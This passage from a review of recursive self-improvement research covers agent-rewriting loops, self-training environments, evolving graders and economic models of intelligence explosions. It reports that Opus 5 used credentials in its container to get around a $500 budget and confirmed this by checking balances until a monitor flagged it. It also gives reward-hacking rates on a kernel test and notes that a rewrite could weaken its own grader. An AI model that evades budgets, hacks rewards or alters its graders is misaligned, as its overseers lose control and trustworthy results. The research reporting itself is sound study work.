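One experiment tested whether the ability to improve agents carries over to a new subject. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics, moved them to grading Olympiad mathematics solutions, and kept the meta agents fixed. Over 50 rounds, the score rose from 0 to 0.63, while the original meta agent produced no improvement. Moving only the meta agent gave 0.62, and moving only the task agent gave 0.10. The gain therefore came mostly from carrying over the procedure for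 making changes. For example, the meta agents had built a tracker that compared scores across versions, and they kept notes on which changes had gone too far.

These gains look larger than they are because the starting agents scored 0 for not putting their answers in the required format, so part of the rise came from learning the format. When the meta agent was free to change and the search ran for 200 rounds, starting from a transferred hyperagent gave 0.64 and starting from scratch gave 0.61, not a significant difference. Experience from other subjects seems to give an early advantage that mostly disappears in a longer search. The experiments kept the grading and the rule for choosing parents fixed, and Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

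### Grading agents on research itself

Weco's AIDE² grades each agent directly on research tasks rather than on a stand-in. In the inner loop, an agent gets working code for a task and a fixed dollar budget for its model calls and experiments. It tries one change after another, sees a public score for each, and chooses one solution to return. The agent's grade is the mean score of the solutions it returns, measured on private held-out data. The tasks come from machine-learning engineering, programming problems with no known best answer, and the design of harnesses for other agents. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the best agent so far. The outer-loop agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner agents on the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, because running an agent on all the tasks costs far more than proposing a rewrite.

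The inner agent never sees the private scores, so the outer loop can't favour agents that merely tune their solutions to the private data. This mattered in practice, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the outer loop rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public scores.

The fixed budget also prevents a rewritten agent from raising its grade simply by using more resources. It can run more experiments only if it uses less of the budget on each one.

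In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a production agent that Weco's engineers developed over two years. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The highest of a hundred noisy grades will be somewhat too high, so the results on four outside benchmarks not used in the selection are better evidence. The ± figures are standard errors.

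| Benchmark | Starting agent | Step 47 | Step 85 (final) | Human-engineered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (Kaggle percentile) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (research code, % improvement) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

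The final agent matches or exceeds the human-engineered one on all four, as Srikanth and colleagues say, but its lead is clear only on programming contests. The lead is about one standard error on MLE-Bench and much less on FML-Bench. The contest result is also a bit less impressive than it looks, because the human-engineered agent did no better there than the stripped-down agent the run started with.

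Both rewritten agents found the same kind of change to the weather forecasting model's numerical method in every run, even though none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting. The other two agents found a comparable solution at most once. The weather result is based on only three runs per agent. Most of the improvement on the outside benchmarks came by step 47, and only the contest score rose clearly after that.

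The new harness also helped other models. With a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 on ALE-Bench in the final harness, slightly more than the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored in the original one (1796). On MLE-Bench, however, the new harness did not measurably improve Fable 5's results. Stronger models may make some of these rewrites unnecessary.

### What the final agent does differently

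The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution, so nearly everything it tried descended from a single early draft. The final agent labels its drafts with one of five strategies, such as "conservative" or "aggressive rewrite". In most steps it chooses between strategies with UCB1, a standard rule that in its usual form picks the strategy $s$ with the highest value of

$$\bar{r}_s + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln N}{n_s}}$$

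where $\bar{r}_s$ is the strategy's average score so far, $n_s$ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and $N$ is the total number of tries. The second term is large for strategies that the agent has rarely tried, so a poor first result doesn't rule a strategy out for good. Every five steps, the agent also takes its best solution and develops it under a different strategy. If one approach has stopped paying off, this lets the agent change direction without losing the progress it has made.

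The agent's use of context (the text that the model reads at each step) also changed. The starting agent put every earlier solution and its output into each prompt, so the prompts kept growing. The final agent includes only a short summary of the original code and recent attempts. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter on MLE-Bench and 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench, which left more money for experiments. The change also fixed a serious failure in the larger-budget tests, where 48 of the starting agent's ALE-Bench runs had ended early because the prompt exceeded the model's length limit.

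The final agent also has a simple memory for failures. It includes up to three recurring error messages in its prompts, but only when at least 15% of the solutions in a run have bugs. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which of the agent's many components are responsible for its performance, and some may be useless leftovers, like the penalty for lucky scores, which never changed a choice.

One rewrite repaired a grader. On one task, a single failed test case crashed the private scoring script and wiped out the results for all the other cases. The final agent includes a small patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues find it interesting that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The patch looks legitimate, but it lets an agent keep credit that it would previously have lost, so some of the rise in the grade may come from the patch and not from better research.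 It also means that a rewrite could affect how the system calculated private scores, so an agent could probably weaken a grader as well as repair one.

The agents showed no sign of becoming more prone to reward hacking. On a version of the kernel test that was not used for selection, the starting agent hacked 21 of 38 cases (55%), the agent at step 47 hacked 15 (39%), and the final agent hacked 12 (32%). The human-engineered agent hacked 15 (39%). The final agent's lead over the human-engineered one is only three cases, and the fall from 21 to 12 is about two standard errors. The fall may be due to an instruction that the final agent adds to every code-writing prompt, reminding the model that a private test will score its solution, but nobody has tested this.

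### Changing data, weights and harness together

A better harness helps a model use the abilities it already has, but some abilities may require training. *RSIGym* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment in which an agent can change training data, training settings and the harness in the same run. The agent works in a small container without a GPU and calls on five separate services to train models, run them, generate data with frontier models, run evaluations, and execute code on isolated machines. The agent therefore doesn't have to build a training pipeline from scratch. Another program checks every call against the agent's permissions and its budget of $500 per run, which doesn't include the cost of the research agent's own model.

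In the main experiment, each research agent had to improve Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a model with no training in following instructions, which started in a minimal harness. On each benchmark, the share of the gap to a perfect score that the agent closed is

$$\frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

and RSI-Index is the average of these shares over five benchmarks. Claude Opus 5 had the best result of six agents, at 0.481. The lowest was 0.208, for GPT-6 Sol.

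| Benchmark | Before | After Opus 5's changes | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes) | 17.67% | 50.33% | 40% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 10.49% | 26.97% | 18% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 31.67% | 97.78% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 51.33% | 83.33% | 66% |
| SkillsBench (office, science and finance tasks) | 1.65% | 21.21% | 20% |

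These are large gains for a few hundred dollars each, but each row comes from a separate run that produced a separate system, so no single model improved this much at everything. The agents could test their systems on the benchmark tasks while they worked, so the scores are not held-out. The starting point was also low, and ordinary post-training would probably have achieved some of the improvement. On AIME and GPQA, the new harnesses sample several answers and combine them, which uses more computing power per question, and the index doesn't account for this.

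Harness changes seem to have been more reliable than training. When Opus 5 could change only the training data, the model succeeded in 6 more of 300 attempts on SWE-bench and 5 fewer of 267 on Terminal-Bench. When it could change only the harness of a related, instruction-tuned model, the scores rose by 16.7 and 12.0 percentage points. Meng and colleagues also compared more and less heavily trained versions of a model in the same harness, and the more heavily trained version scored lower in eight of ten comparisons. These tests were small, but several agents responded to such results by training more lightly.

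In one run without internet access, Opus 5 formatted its training data with the model's reasoning inside the ordinary message text. The trained models learned not to reason, and they scored between 3.4% and 5.6% on Opus 5's development test. More data in the same format didn't help. Opus 5 then found the cause and trained a model on 690 of the original model's own attempts, with the reasoning stored correctly. That model scored 7.9% in the final evaluation, below the 10.5% the model scored before any training. Training worked better in a run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, where training on 227 trajectories taught the model to format its tool calls correctly, and its development score on SWE-bench tasks rose from 0.344 to 0.600 in the same harness.

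Agents also need reliable tests for choosing between versions. When Qwen3.8-27B tried to improve itself, it selected a version that scored 0.750 on six SkillsBench tasks, compared with 0.582 for the original weights. On all 37 tasks, the selected version scored 0.563 and the original 0.567.

Meng and colleagues stopped one run because Opus 5 had found a way around the $500 budget. The container held the credentials for Opus 5's own model, and requests made with them didn't count towards the budget. Opus 5 checked its balance before and after such requests to confirm this. A monitoring agent reported the workaround after 15 successful requests, worth about six cents.

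### Letting the updated system take over the research

In RSIGym's main experiment, Opus 5 improves a Qwen model, but the improved model never does any research. *RSI-Env* adds this step. It starts with Qwen3.8-27B in a minimal harness and gives it up to ten rounds of three hours each. The agent can rewrite its harness, retrain its weights, or both. The controller that holds the private evaluation data checks that the new version loads and runs. The new version then conducts the next round, with access to all the earlier notes, code and failed experiments.

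In the clearest example, the agent's goal was to use knowledge more accurately. It first changed its harness, which raised its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 82% to 85%. The updated system then wrote 48 training examples and retrained itself on them, and accuracy rose to 88%. The run was recursive in that the improved system produced the next improvement, although there were only two updates in almost 28 hours.

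The same run lowered the agent's score on GPQA Diamond from 65.2% to 53.0% and on Terminal-Bench from 12.4% to 5.6%, but raised its score on AIME from 53.3% to 66.7%. The average change across the four benchmarks was 0.1 points. An agent that trains itself for one goal can easily lose skills it will need for the next round of research.

The acceptance rule doesn't prevent this, because a new version only has to run to be accepted. In another run, the agent's goal was to improve on SimpleQA itself, and it could ask for its benchmark score, but it still ended at 65.6%, more than 16 points below where it started. In RSI-Env, a weaker version takes over the research, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker versions only as possible branches in an archive.

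Stronger outside models were not consistently better at improving the agent. When GPT-5.6 Sol did the research without benchmark feedback, the agent's GPQA score fell in all four runs. But Sol never accepted a change to the weights and used only about 1.2 of the 30 available hours, while the self-improving agent used 25 to 29. The comparison may reflect how long each model worked more than how good it was at research.

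### Evolving the grader alongside the agent

A fixed grader eventually limits all of these loops. Alex Iacob, quoted by the University of Cambridge, calls this limit "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". A biased grader causes problems even sooner, and some work, such as writing a good research paper, has no automatic test.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine, developed by Iacob and colleagues, improves the grader as part of the same search. It divides the search into periods called epochs:

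1. During an epoch, one evaluator stays fixed and grades all the agents, so their scores are comparable.
2. The search also produces new evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples that people have labelled, such as papers with known acceptance decisions.
3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on this set.
4. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, because 70% from a lenient judge and 70% from a strict one don't mean the same thing.

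To avoid choosing an evaluator that was merely lucky, the system compares cautious estimates of their accuracy. If an evaluator has been right $S$ times and wrong $F$ times, its estimate is a low percentile of the distribution

$$\text{Beta}(1+S,\ 1+F)$$

An evaluator that was right in 4 of 4 cases scores 0.55 at the 5th percentile, while one that was right in 80 of 90 scores about 0.82.

There is suggestive evidence that this produces better coding agents. On held-out tasks from DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, the pass rate was 82.1% for an agent from a search that combined the ordinary tests with an evolving code reviewer, and 75.0% for one from a search that used the tests alone. These percentages are consistent with a set of 112 tasks, in which case the difference would be eight tasks, or a little more than one standard error. On Polyglot, the scores were 71.7% and 69.9%, respectively.

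The effect was larger for writing papers, where there was no test to start with. An earlier AI reviewer had accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human ones. To correct this, Iacob and colleagues gave later reviewers credit for rejecting AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted AI and human papers at similar rates but was somewhat less accurate overall. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers from a writer that evolved alongside such reviewers, compared with 21.8% from a writer with a fixed reviewer and a similar search budget.

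No human reviewers read these papers, so the result shows that the writer got better at convincing AI reviewers. One of the four reviewers came from the same search, but the writer also did better with the other three. The correction for leniency treats every AI-written paper that the old reviewer accepted as deserving rejection, so a reviewer would lose credit for accepting a good one.

The human-labelled examples also set a new limit. They can show which of two reviewers agrees more often with past human decisions, but they give little evidence of how well either would judge papers much better than any in the set. To keep raising the standard, people would have to label new examples as the agents improve. Using labelled examples is still useful progress, because collecting human judgements of papers is easier than writing a program that recognises a good one.

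## Testing whether improvement speeds up later improvement

Even with a good grader, a loop can keep improving an agent without getting better at improving it. Progress speeds up only if the loop's ability to find improvements grows faster than the difficulty of finding them.

A series of accepted rewrites can't tell these cases apart. In Weco's main run, the accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Srikanth and colleagues take this as evidence of a sustained trend, but any long series of noisy grades will contain several new records. If 100 agents differed only by chance, the $k$th would have a 1 in $k$ chance of being the best so far, so the expected number of new records after the first agent is

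$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{100} \approx 4.2$$

Weco's three runs produced seven, two and four accepted rewrites, an average of 4.3. The final agent did better than the first agent on outside benchmarks, but those benchmarks don't measure whether the loop got better at improving agents.

### What a convincing test needs

To find out whether an improved agent is also a better improver, researchers can put it in charge of the loop and compare it with the agent that had the job before. A convincing comparison has four requirements:

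- **Equal budgets.** An agent that can afford twice as many rewrites will probably find more improvements even if its ideas are no better.
- **A fixed comparison agent.** The old improver has to stay as it was, and both improvers have to start from the same agent.
- **Held-out tasks.** The final agents need a fresh test on tasks that played no part in choosing the rewrites.
- **Enough repeats.** One lucky rewrite early in a run can put either improver ahead.

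Srikanth and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind, which they call the ignition test. Both arms started from the agent that the main run had accepted at step 47. In one arm, that agent also proposed the rewrites. In the other, Weco's human-engineered agent proposed them, as it had in the main run. Each arm had three runs of 50 steps. The mean final grade was 0.780 when the step-47 agent proposed the rewrites and 0.782 when the human-engineered agent did.

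The step-47 agent's mean grade reached roughly its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent. With three runs per arm, one early success can shift the mean substantially, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The step-47 agent might find the same gains in half the time, but they conclude only that it is not obviously worse at the job.

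The final grade may also have been the wrong thing to compare. The main run had continued from the same step-47 agent with the human-engineered agent in charge, and it finished at 0.778. All of these searches may have been approaching the limit of what a better harness can do for this model on these tasks. If so, a better improver would reach that limit sooner but finish with about the same grade. The grades also come from the same tasks that were used to choose which rewrites to keep. The researchers did not run each final agent on outside benchmarks, because of the cost.

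### The price of a clear answer

Suppose the final grades vary between runs with a standard deviation of $s$, and the true difference between the two improvers is $d$. A common approximation for the number of runs needed in each arm is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{d^2}$$

With this many runs, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If $s$ is 0.01 and $d$ is 0.005, each arm needs 64 runs. At 50 steps per run, that means grading 6,400 rewrites across the two arms. Weco's main run took eight days to complete 99 rewrites. At that speed, the test would take about 17 months if the runs were done one at a time.

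With the same spread, three runs per arm could reliably detect only differences of about 0.023 or more, nearly a third of the main run's total gain over eight days. The actual minimum is larger, because the approximation is poor for so few runs. The ignition test could therefore have missed a useful improvement in the improver.

A larger difference would take far fewer runs to detect. Researchers might get one by letting several generations of improved agents take charge in turn and then comparing the last with the first. If the gains compound, the difference should grow with each generation.

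### What the surveys accept as evidence

Liu, Feng and colleagues note in *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) that a system with a fixed improver can keep producing better agents, and they call for rigorous evaluation of the improver itself.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), whose survey has the same title as Chen and colleagues' *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, use three criteria: gains on tasks, retention of earlier capabilities, and a better procedure for producing updates. They also compare how well studies control for resources, test independently, check transfer and follow the system over several rounds. They conclude that systems can retain useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing later ones, but they find no demonstration that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

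This verdict fits the experiments. AIDE² improved at its tasks, but the RSI-Env agent lost other skills when it retrained itself, and the Hyperagents' transferred improvement procedure lost most of its early advantage in a longer search.

### A model of when progress accelerates

Economists approach the question with a model of how research effort turns into progress. Let $A$ be the level of software, such as how efficiently a laboratory's algorithms use computing power, and let $E$ be research effort. Apart from a constant, the growth rate of $A$ is

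$$g = E^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.

As long as people do the research, better software doesn't produce more researchers. But if AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. $E$ then rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$. Progress accelerates only if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, or equivalently if

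$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

If $\lambda$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.5, then $r$ is 1.2, and each doubling of $A$ multiplies the growth rate by $2^{0.1}$, an increase of about 7%. If $\beta$ is instead 0.75, then $r$ is 0.8, and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by $2^{-0.15}$, a decrease of about 10%. After ten doublings, software would be growing twice as fast as at the start in the first case and about a third as fast in the second.

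Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a simpler illustration. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months and progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half and progress is speeding up.

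Progress that is slowing down can still be very fast. Eth and Davidson calculate that if $r$ is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. If $r$ is above 1, it can't stay there forever, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do, however good the software gets.

### What the history of research suggests about r

Researchers can estimate $r$ from periods when people did the research. If software efficiency improved at a steady rate while effort grew, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency tripled every year while effort doubled, for example, $r$ would be $\ln 3 / \ln 2$, or about 1.6.

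Bloom, Jones and colleagues showed in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the same rate of progress has taken more and more research in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. Improvements therefore get harder to find ($\beta$ is above zero), but $r$ can still be above 1. For computer hardware, Eth and Davidson cite estimates that each doubling of cumulative research spending led to five to seven doublings of computing power per dollar. That spending paid for equipment as well as people, so researchers working with fixed equipment would have achieved less.

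For software, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's analyses:

| Field | Central estimate of $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Image recognition is probably the most relevant, and its 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. The last row is Eth and Davidson's own rough estimate, which compares yearly efficiency gains of 28% with 7% growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They raise their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 because most of these figures leave out post-training and new capabilities. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more and more computing power. Both adjustments are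 judgement calls, and the final range doesn't settle whether $r$ is above 1. Once AI can do all AI research, they think there is a 30% to 60% chance that progress will accelerate on fixed hardware if nobody deliberately slows it down.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). The central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three 90% intervals extend well below 1, to 0.73 and 0.38. Averaging across the areas gives a $\lambda$ of 1.40 and a $\beta$ of 1.01. If software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months, as one recent estimate suggests, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

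That timing depends heavily on $\lambda$. A value of 1.40 implies that ten times as many researchers would make progress 25 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with the duplicated effort that Chan and colleagues list among the obstacles. With the same $r$ but a $\lambda$ of 0.6, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. However, the calculation starts from today's pace, and a laboratory that could suddenly run millions of expert-level AI researchers would probably start faster.

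The data also have problems. The estimates measure how efficiently models train, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on how efficiently models run once trained. Researchers approximate effort by counting published authors, which misses unpublished work and may leave out neighbouring fields. Chan and colleagues warn that growth in computing power may have inflated the estimates. The Transformer, for example, gives large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale, so it would have looked like a smaller advance if computing power had stayed the same.

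### An estimate for partly automated research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI already helps enough for progress to keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

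$$\text{return to research} \times \text{research gain per index point} \times \text{index points from better algorithms} > 1$$

They put the first number at 1, since algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. The last number is about 6.5, which is how many index points a model gains when its training becomes $e$ (about 2.7) times more efficient. Each extra index point therefore has to raise research effort by about 15%.

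The actual gain seems to be lower. Anthropic's engineers say AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues doubt this, but even if it is true, it works out to about 9% per point over the 16 points gained since early 2025. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself in this sense, but that the gain per point is probably rising.

This conclusion depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year when post-training is included. Putting that number into their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the rough 9% would already be enough. Another estimate, 2.5-fold growth for initial training at the largest scales, raises the threshold to about 18%. The calculation shows which numbers to collect, but it can't yet rule out that the threshold is close.

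Acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training has two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Once that step uses almost no computing power, overall efficiency has roughly doubled, and further work on the step can save little more. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster. Rapid progress could therefore end when laboratories run out of such problems.

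### Whether research can speed up without more chips

The simple model treats research as if it needed only researchers. In practice, somebody has to run the experiments, and past some point it may not matter how many AI researchers are designing them if the number of chips stays fixed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) expresses this objection with a standard formula from economics:

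$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha) L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is computing power and $L$ is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight $\alpha$ is the importance of computing power, and $\rho$ measures how easily labour can replace it. If $\rho$ is negative, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above $\alpha^{1/\rho}$. With equal weights, the limits are:

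| $\rho$ | Maximum speed-up on fixed chips |
|---|---|
| −1 | 2x |
| −0.4 | 6x |
| −0.2 | 32x |
| −0.1 | 1,024x |
| 0 | No limit |

An estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to about −0.4, which would limit AI research to six times its present pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) expresses how easily one input replaces the other as an elasticity of substitution, and uses a value of 0.61 from an existing Epoch AI model. In Forethought's formula with equal weights, this would limit the speed-up to about 3x. The paper's range of 0 to 0.83 corresponds to limits from 1x (no speed-up) to about 30x.

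The weights matter as much as $\rho$. At $\rho = -0.2$, the limit is 32x if computing power has a weight of a half, about 8x if the weight is two-thirds, and 243x if it is one-third. A laboratory's spending would help estimate the weights, but Cunningham and colleagues found no complete public breakdown of how laboratories divide research budgets between people, experiments and running AI agents.

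Forethought gives several reasons to think that the manufacturing estimates are too pessimistic. The ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold in the manufacturing data, while automated research could increase labour many thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. The median guess among eight surveyed AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. Laboratories could also shift to work that needs few large experiments, such as improving harnesses.

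The most important reply is that research needs experiments, and better algorithms let the same chips run more of them. This works if small experiments remain informative, but more efficient algorithms won't be enough if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, because laboratories will use those algorithms to train larger models. Forethought answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without stopping progress. That is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection, but the supply of chips and the number of researchers were both growing, so it doesn't show how fast progress would be with a fixed supply of chips.

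Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This shows that developers can extrapolate a long way when they scale up a known method, but it is weaker evidence that they could use small runs to predict which of two new methods will be better at large scale.

The most direct evidence comes from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which analysed data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In the paper's baseline model, labour easily replaces computing power. When the model accounts for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments, labour can hardly replace it at all. So the same data can suggest that compute would or would not prevent an intelligence explosion, depending on whether useful experiments have to keep growing.

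Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithmic efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Some software improvements therefore seem to need more chips to be useful. However, developers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more chips each year. With a fixed supply, they would look for different methods, and nobody knows how many they would find.

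Training time is another limit, since a frontier model can take three months or more to train. Eth and Davidson reply that laboratories could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each run. If the first run took two months and every later one took 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into eight months. If each took 90% as long, they would fit into 20 months. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs can't also be used to make the models better.

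After weighing the compute objection, Forethought puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10% to 40%. By its definition, effective training compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) must grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. Eth and Davidson's estimate of 30% to 60% covers any sustained acceleration, so the two forecasts are compatible.

Ho and Whitfill argue that the data behind this debate are less reliable than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and measure their progress. Laboratories could save money by using AI agents in place of the extra researchers. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers,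 twice the computing power, or both.

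## Measuring how much AI speeds up research inside laboratories

Until a laboratory runs experiments of that kind, anyone estimating how much AI speeds up its research has to use less direct evidence. AI companies published a lot of this evidence in 2026. The headline results range from no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind to 45 times as much code per engineer at Anthropic, mainly because the companies measure different things.

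Benchmark scores are the easiest figures to find, but they say little about a laboratory's pace. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 gives the model 57.9% on what the company calls its RSI Index, up from 41.7% for GPT-5.5. A rise like this means that the newer model does better on the tested tasks. It doesn't show how much of a researcher's week goes into such tasks, whether researchers trust the model with them, or how long everyone then waits for chips. (RSIGym's index has nearly the same name but measures how far an agent improves a Qwen model on five benchmarks, so OpenAI's 57.9% can't be compared with the 0.481 that Opus 5 scored there.)

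The table lists measures of actual research work, roughly from the easiest to collect to the most informative.

| Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Lines of code, or the share that AI wrote | More code is not the same as more progress |
| Agents' running time and cost | Counts what goes in, not what comes out |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | People are bad at judging how fast they would work without AI |
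| Success on tasks that researchers delegate | Covers only the work they choose to hand over |
| Trials that compare work with and without AI | Hard to run once people refuse to work without AI |
| Rate of capability gain, after allowing for computing power | Arrives late, and depends on how one combines benchmarks |

The last measure comes closest to measuring how much AI speeds up research, because it is based on what the research produces. In a July note, METR (2026) points out that it also requires an estimate of how much people and training compute contributed, and that the gain can be seen only in a finished model.

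### From a faster task to a faster laboratory

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, relates the speed-up of one part of a job to the speed-up of the whole. The earlier calculation of how much a faster kernel speeds up training used it, and it applies equally to people's time. If AI makes 60% of a researcher's work ten times faster, the whole becomes $1/(0.4 + 0.6/10)$, or about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did that 60% instantly, the whole would be only 2.5 times faster. After the tenfold speed-up, the work AI doesn't speed up takes 87% of the researcher's time, up from 40%. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its own staff's effort and become the bottleneck.

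The law can also be used in reverse to check a claim. Anyone who says AI makes them four times as productive at their old work is implying that AI has taken over tasks that used to fill at least 75% of their time.

But people take on different work when they have AI tools. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the engineer in charge estimated a person would have needed four years. Anthropic counts this as work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so it didn't save anyone four years. For this reason, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls "fraction of work done by AIs" relatively useless. That's a bit harsh, since the fraction does show how widely people use AI, but we can't use it in Amdahl's law without knowing what people would have done instead.

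A survey by METR (2026) tried to separate AI's effect on the speed of work from its effect on the value of that work. The median participant reported working 3x as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work rose 1.4x to 2x. When asked about value with the same wording for each date, participants estimated 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and forecast 2.5x for March 2027.

### What OpenAI measured

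OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still choose the tasks and judge the results, so a laboratory with a very good intern could still depend on its researchers for both.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. This measures running time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, so agents ran for 24.8 hours for every eight hours a person worked, including the time of subagents that other agents launched. Before June, the ratio was below one. The median researcher used more than $600 of model output a day at public prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

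These numbers show very fast adoption, but running time is an odd way to measure it. An agent that spends eight hours repeating a failed command adds a full workday to the total. If OpenAI replaced its model with one that did the same work in half the time, the figure would fall to about 1.6 even though research would go faster.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025. This measure is closer to research output, but OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power grew a lot over the same period, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. Researchers also ask each other for help less often. Posts fell in one of the main internal channels for technical support, and several teams saw fewer people at the office hours they held to help with experiments. One of those teams stopped holding office hours so it could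 work on other improvements. Agents do seem to be removing a source of delay here, but these changes can't be converted into a percentage speedup.

OpenAI's most informative data show that from January to July, agents completed a generally growing share of the tasks that researchers gave them, at several levels of difficulty. Even so, people had to step in during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The data are limited because an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an uncertain outcome, which may include much of the open-ended work. An intervention could be anything from a one-line clarification to a rescue. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these metrics do.

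### Code and staff estimates at Anthropic

Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". According to the news outlet Infobae, Anthropic's securities filing in October said that Claude's share was above 90% in September and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

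Anthropic also surveyed its research teams in March. The median respondent of 130 estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

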